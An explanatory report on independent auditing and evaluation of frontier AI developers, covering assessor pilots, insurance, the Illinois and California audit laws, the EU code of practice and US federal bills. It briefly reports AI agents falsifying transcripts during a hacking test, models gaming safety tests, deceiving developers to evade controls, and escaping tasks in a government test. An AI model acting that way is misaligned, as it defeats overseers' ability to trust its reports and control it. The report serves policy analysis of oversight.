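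NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought these terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

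OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, was glad that OpenAI was doing the pilots at all, since they were voluntary, but saw them as a retreat from the pledge.

None of these terms lets an assessor stop a release. An assessor can alert executives and eventually publish its findings, and Transluce can also complain to the board's committee. That may be enough if a company fears embarrassment, but at Brumadinho, Vale largely ignored the engineers' recommendations.

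### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit is at least ten times what it cost to certify a typical site to ISO 14001. They describe their figures as very uncertain, and automation could lower the cost. The proposal is for developers of the most capable models, which have far larger budgets than a small company that builds a customer-service tool. Such a company should not have to pay that much. For the developers the proposal covers, an audit that misses a dangerous ability would be poor value even if it cost less.

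Developers have better grounds for worrying about secrecy. An outsider's laptop gives thieves one more way to steal a model, and a published account of a weakness could help attackers. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and prospective buyers under strict conditions. Particularly sensitive material could stay on the premises, where only part of the audit team would see it.

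That deals with theft, but it leaves the public relying on experts who can't show their evidence. Cotra (2026), one of the METR employees who investigated the break-in, thinks this is premature. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra says the science of losing control of AI has no settled methods. A company's models may score well on a safety test because training taught them to game it. Financial auditors can keep a client's invoices private because accountants agree on how to check them, but AI assessors have no such agreement, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. Cotra still considers outside assessment valuable.

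People who can do this work are also scarce, and METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told EconoTimes that reviewers need expertise in the particular system and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Good software around a model can also let it outperform a stronger one. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, with endorsements for specialities such as security, and letting a lead auditor hire subcontractors. This should work if the field grows slowly enough to train people. If every developer suddenly needs an audit, some will get auditors with the wrong expertise, like a fresh-produce expert auditing a peanut plant.

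### Assessors who need an invitation

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw.

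Neither METR nor Transluce depends on fees from developers. METR is funded by donations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and desks. METR has also publicly contradicted Anthropic, with a finding on the early-warning threshold that was awkward for a company that presents itself as careful.

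But an assessor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR cannot do this work unless developers invite it, and it acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relations with them influenced its process and wording. Goodfire's independence is also in question because the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, which to Mowshowitz looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

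In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly after someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and repeated their readings. In the AI arrangements, someone other than the developer pays, at least for METR and Transluce, but the developer still chooses the assessor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to audit the auditors. At AAL-3 and above, they would also require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

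### Insurers as an alternative paymaster

Insurers once paid for electrical testing because they covered losses from fires. An insurer that covered AI developers could likewise insist on an assessor it chose, and it would have a financial reason to want to know about problems. Such a market has begun to form. Armilla says that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 in its underwriting, and two of Brundage's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company.

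The first difficulty for insurers is setting a price. Boilers exploded often enough for Hartford to learn which defects mattered. Suppose instead that ten AI developers operate for ten years without a catastrophe. That record is consistent with a yearly risk close to zero, but also with a yearly risk of 3% per developer, which would still leave about a 5% chance of a decade with no catastrophe. The fair yearly premium to cover one developer for $1 billion could therefore be almost nothing or $30 million. The insurer would have even less basis for deciding how large a discount to give a certified developer. By the tenth year, most of the record would also come from models that nobody uses any more.

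Fire underwriters in 1892 also had little experience with electric light and relied on inspections, but they soon got data from electrical fires in individual buildings.

A single flaw in an AI model may cause losses at many businesses at once. An insurer might have 1,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of a faulty AI system. If the faults are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million a year and has less than a 0.2% chance of paying more than $20 million. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and a single flaw would hit them all, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. Inspecting each customer carefully would hardly help, because the flaw is in the model they share. The insurer might sensibly refuse the business or exclude AI from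 its policies, as standard American policy wording has allowed since January 2026.

A policy also limits how much the insurer pays. If a developer has $1 billion of cover and its model causes $100 billion of harm, the insurer pays for 1% of the loss. Hartford's policies also had limits, but the losses above them were much smaller. Insurers therefore have the most reason to inspect for risks of frequent, moderate losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, and the least reason to inspect for the disasters people fear most from frontier AI.

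Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle insurers' pending requests about what they may exclude, and to require frontier companies that want public contracts to carry explicit cover for AI risks. A developer would then have to find a willing insurer, who would probably want to see an audit before naming a price. But the pressure to get the audit would come from the government's purchasing terms, at least until insurers had enough losses of their own to learn from.

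## Legislatures write private AI auditors into law, 2025–2026

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York already required such developers to publish safety information but left them to check their own compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, SB 315, according to MLex (2026).

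### Who must hire an auditor in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A company with a very capable model but little revenue is therefore exempt.

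The Act deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only cases in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

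From 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal deployment. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require any of these subjects by name. But the Act does not set capability thresholds itself, so Alder and Birch, the two invented developers with different limits, could keep those limits in Illinois too.

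However, they would have to do so publicly. If Alder raised a limit because a new model had exceeded it, and the change was material, it would have 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Under ISO/IEC 42001, perhaps only the auditor would have noticed the change.

### What the Illinois auditor judges

The auditor must conduct "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers frameworks and transparency. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has a framework covering the listed subjects, follows it and publishes what it should. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. Nobody has to certify that a model is safe, and the auditor does not have to test it.

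The same section brings the auditor closer to examining the danger itself, because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor could report a breach if Alder publicly calls a model's biological risk low while its own records indicate otherwise, but would have much less to go on if Alder never tested the model properly and honestly believes it is safe.

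The report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any "material deviations", but the Act defines neither phrase. Suppose Alder's framework lists 40 tests for each release, and its staff ran 39. An auditor who counts tests would probably call that substantial compliance, but a more thoughtful auditor might not if the missing test was the one on dangerous viruses. The first auditors will therefore largely decide how strict the law is.

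Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but cannot make the payment depend on the result. Unlike ISO/IEC 42006, the Act does not specifically ban consulting, although accepted auditing standards might well stop auditors from reviewing their own advice. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit first, similar to the mock surveys that hospitals buy.

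The auditor can see unredacted copies of all materials reasonably necessary for the work. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions could make it harder for the auditor to defend an unwelcome finding later.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted copy, so they might struggle to tell whether the developer removed a trade secret or something embarrassing. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic faced the same problem.

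The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get an audit. They also include failing to follow the developer's own framework, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) emphasises. For the smallest company under the audit rule, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. Developers may worry more about the publicity. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in the process.

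Employees may notice things an auditor never sees. The Act protects staff responsible for addressing catastrophic risk if they report a danger or a violation to the state, and large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of internal deployment, normally every three months, more often than audits take place.

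They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours. The Hugging Face break-in probably would not have qualified. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The most relevant definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes such behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking, and some agents falsified their transcripts, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the incident qualified.

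The wait until 2028 gives companies time to prepare and auditors time to hire. If the length of the software tasks that models can manage keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, it will be about 30 times as great in January 2028 as when Pritzker signed the Act. At METR's older long-run rate of doubling every six to seven months, it would be six to eight times as great. The Act sets no date by which the first audit must finish.

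### California registers auditors, and Virginia studies licences

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates "independent verification organisations", private auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the designation criteria and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Designated organisations must report to the agency and the legislature each year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. If the agency takes until the deadline, the first reports will not arrive before 2029.

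The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls this a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

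That presumption would have made a certificate very valuable and given developers a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit against an identified standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. New Mexico's jury instructions treat compliance with industry standards in much the same way.

Legislators also dropped a later plan for a state commission that would write two levels of AI safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The agency will instead convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups should bring in knowledge the state lacks, but they also give the industry a say in the criteria for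 its own assessors, as consensus standards usually do.

AB 1405 covers the auditors themselves. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and an account of its methods. Registration requires no examination, and the register must carry a statement that California does not endorse the auditors on it. The conduct rules are stricter. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, or assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. They may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would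 also have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards, but the final law does not.

Each report must list the matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any serious gaps in access. This is useful because a certifier that avoids awkward records would have to disclose that it had not examined them. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of the law's rules on reports and independence.

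The two Californian laws prepare for audits that the state has so far been reluctant to require. Legislators removed an annual audit requirement from the state's frontier AI law before passing it in 2025, and removed similar clauses from several other AI bills. In a letter that the committee quotes, the Chamber and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and asked for professional standards first. Their concern is reasonable, but auditors will have trouble building a profession if no one is required to hire them.

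Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent verification organisations and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that HB 797 itself imposes no requirements on verification organisations.

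### The European route

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the European Union's AI Act uses a method that the EU has long applied to products such as toys and machinery. European standards bodies write a "harmonised" standard at the European Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless evidence shows otherwise.

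ISO/IEC 42001 was not written for that purpose. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act, including procedures for testing, handling data and reporting serious incidents. Providers must also reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own risk criteria, so a company could hold a valid certificate while its product broke the Act.

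To fill this gap, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafted prEN 18286, a quality management standard written specifically for Article 17. In October 2025 it became the first of the AI Act's planned standards to go out for public comment. The Commission had wanted the whole set by April 2025. Delays to the standards were one reason for the 2026 amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. Companies can use the draft to prepare, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

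Even with a finished standard, relatively few companies would need a private certifier. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, providers assess their own conformity. The Act requires a notified body, the kind of certifier that approved PIP's breast implants, mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one under other laws.

Frontier models come under separate rules for general-purpose AI. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that developers of these models can sign to help show that they meet the Act's binding duties. Some models pose what the EU calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control. Signatories agree to test these models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too.

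A developer can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified people are scarce, so this exception could apply quite often.

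The code comes closer to assessing frontier risk than the Illinois audit does, because outsiders test the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

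### How the laws compare with past failures

Audits failed at factories, food plants and a dam because clients chose lenient auditors, the audit did not cover the hazard, or nobody acted on a warning. The table compares the new schemes on these and related weaknesses.

| Weakness | Illinois | California | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment of the auditor | Developer chooses and pays; fee cannot depend on the result | Same for designated organisations | Developer chooses |
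| Scope | The Act and the developer's own framework | Compliance with state law, or a voluntary assessment of risks | Systemic risks of the model |
| Surprise checks | None required | None required | None required of evaluators |
| Re-testing by the state | None required | None required | Commission may test the model |
| Liability | Fines on the developer; no special rule for auditors | An audit is evidence, but not conclusive | Fines on the developer; no special rule for evaluators |
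| Withdrawal of approval | No state approval to withdraw | State can end a designation or remove an auditor from the register | No official approval to withdraw |

Choice of auditor is the least reformed of these. A ban on paying by results removes the most direct incentive to write a favorable report, but an auditor who writes a harsh one can still lose next year's contract. Illinois does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, whereas even Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit on paper. Neither American state assigns auditors or pays them from a common fund, the changes that accompanied more honest reports in the Gujarat experiment.

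California can remove auditors for misconduct, but somebody has to discover it first. Members of the public can report misconduct, but they would rarely know that an auditor had missed a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. Unless someone repeats some of the auditors' work, as state inspectors did at accredited hospitals, a lenient AI auditor could keep a clean record for years.

Re-testing need not be expensive. Suppose ten developers fall under the Illinois Act, and the state hires a second team to repeat two audits a year at $1 million each. The Act already requires large developers to share the cost of administering it, so each would owe another $200,000 a year. Illinois would need to find qualified people with no ties to the first auditor, and probably to amend the Act to give them access. It would then have a failure rate for AI audits, which nobody has now.

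The value of surprise visits is harder to assess. Unannounced audits made little difference in the factory study, and a developer cannot easily fabricate a year of test records before an announced audit. But it could switch on a monitoring system just for the week of the audit.

### Private auditors or government inspectors

Members of Congress also disagree about who should inspect. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California committee's analysis, the draft would have required a federal centre to license verification organisations and large developers to hire one twice a year. The centre would have been able to suspend or revoke licences, a power Illinois lacks.

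Obernolte and Trahan developed part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. It kept the private auditors but would have overridden new state laws on frontier AI audits and incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised that provision and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

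By early December there were three main proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
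| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before internal or public deployment; binding safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it could limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

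Supporters of private AI auditors argue that governments cannot hire enough experts. Congress gave accredited hospitals deemed status in 1965 for much the same reason. The Foundation for American Innovation hopes that licensing private auditors would attract former AI engineers, insurance specialists and people from government safety institutes, who would build track records. It cites a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

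Competition improves auditing only if customers want a strict auditor. A developer with a release date may prefer a quick and friendly one, as food suppliers often did. Track records would help if they showed how often each auditor missed a serious problem, but measuring that would require re-testing. Under the Great American AI Act, the worst auditors could at least have lost their licences once they were caught.

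As a partial remedy, Anthropic's June policy framework, which the California committee quotes, proposes government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. It would also have evaluators publish whether they disagree with a developer's assessment of its own risks, which goes well beyond checking compliance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to aircraft and argued that a qualified third party should test the most powerful ones for four kinds of risk, and that the government should be able to block those that fail.

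Government inspectors do not need to win a developer's business, and the state can order a halt if they find a serious problem. But they are not reliably better than private auditors at finding such problems. Georgia's inspectors, for example, missed serious problems at the Peanut Corporation's plant. Britain's AI Security Institute has the kind of technical staff that direct inspection needs, but it too let agents escape their task during a test. A government may also be lenient with a company it depends on for defence or economic growth.

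The better historical case for private inspectors comes from nuclear power, where a regulator with its own inspectors backed up the industry's institute. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act might produce something similar if the new regulator checked some of the private work itself. Otherwise, the regulator would rely largely on evidence from an auditor the developer might have chosen when deciding whether to block a model.

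Either kind of evaluator would need methods that work, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law depend on methodologies that do not yet exist. The software industry group BSA likewise told MLex that California should build on national and international standards that are still developing. These objections are good reasons to expect crude early audits but weaker reasons to wait, because assessors learn a lot from doing the work, as Merrill's engineers did when they began testing electrical goods without established standards.

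Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The White House's deadline is part of its nonbinding accord with the companies, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The Illinois audit requirement takes effect a year and a day after that deadline.
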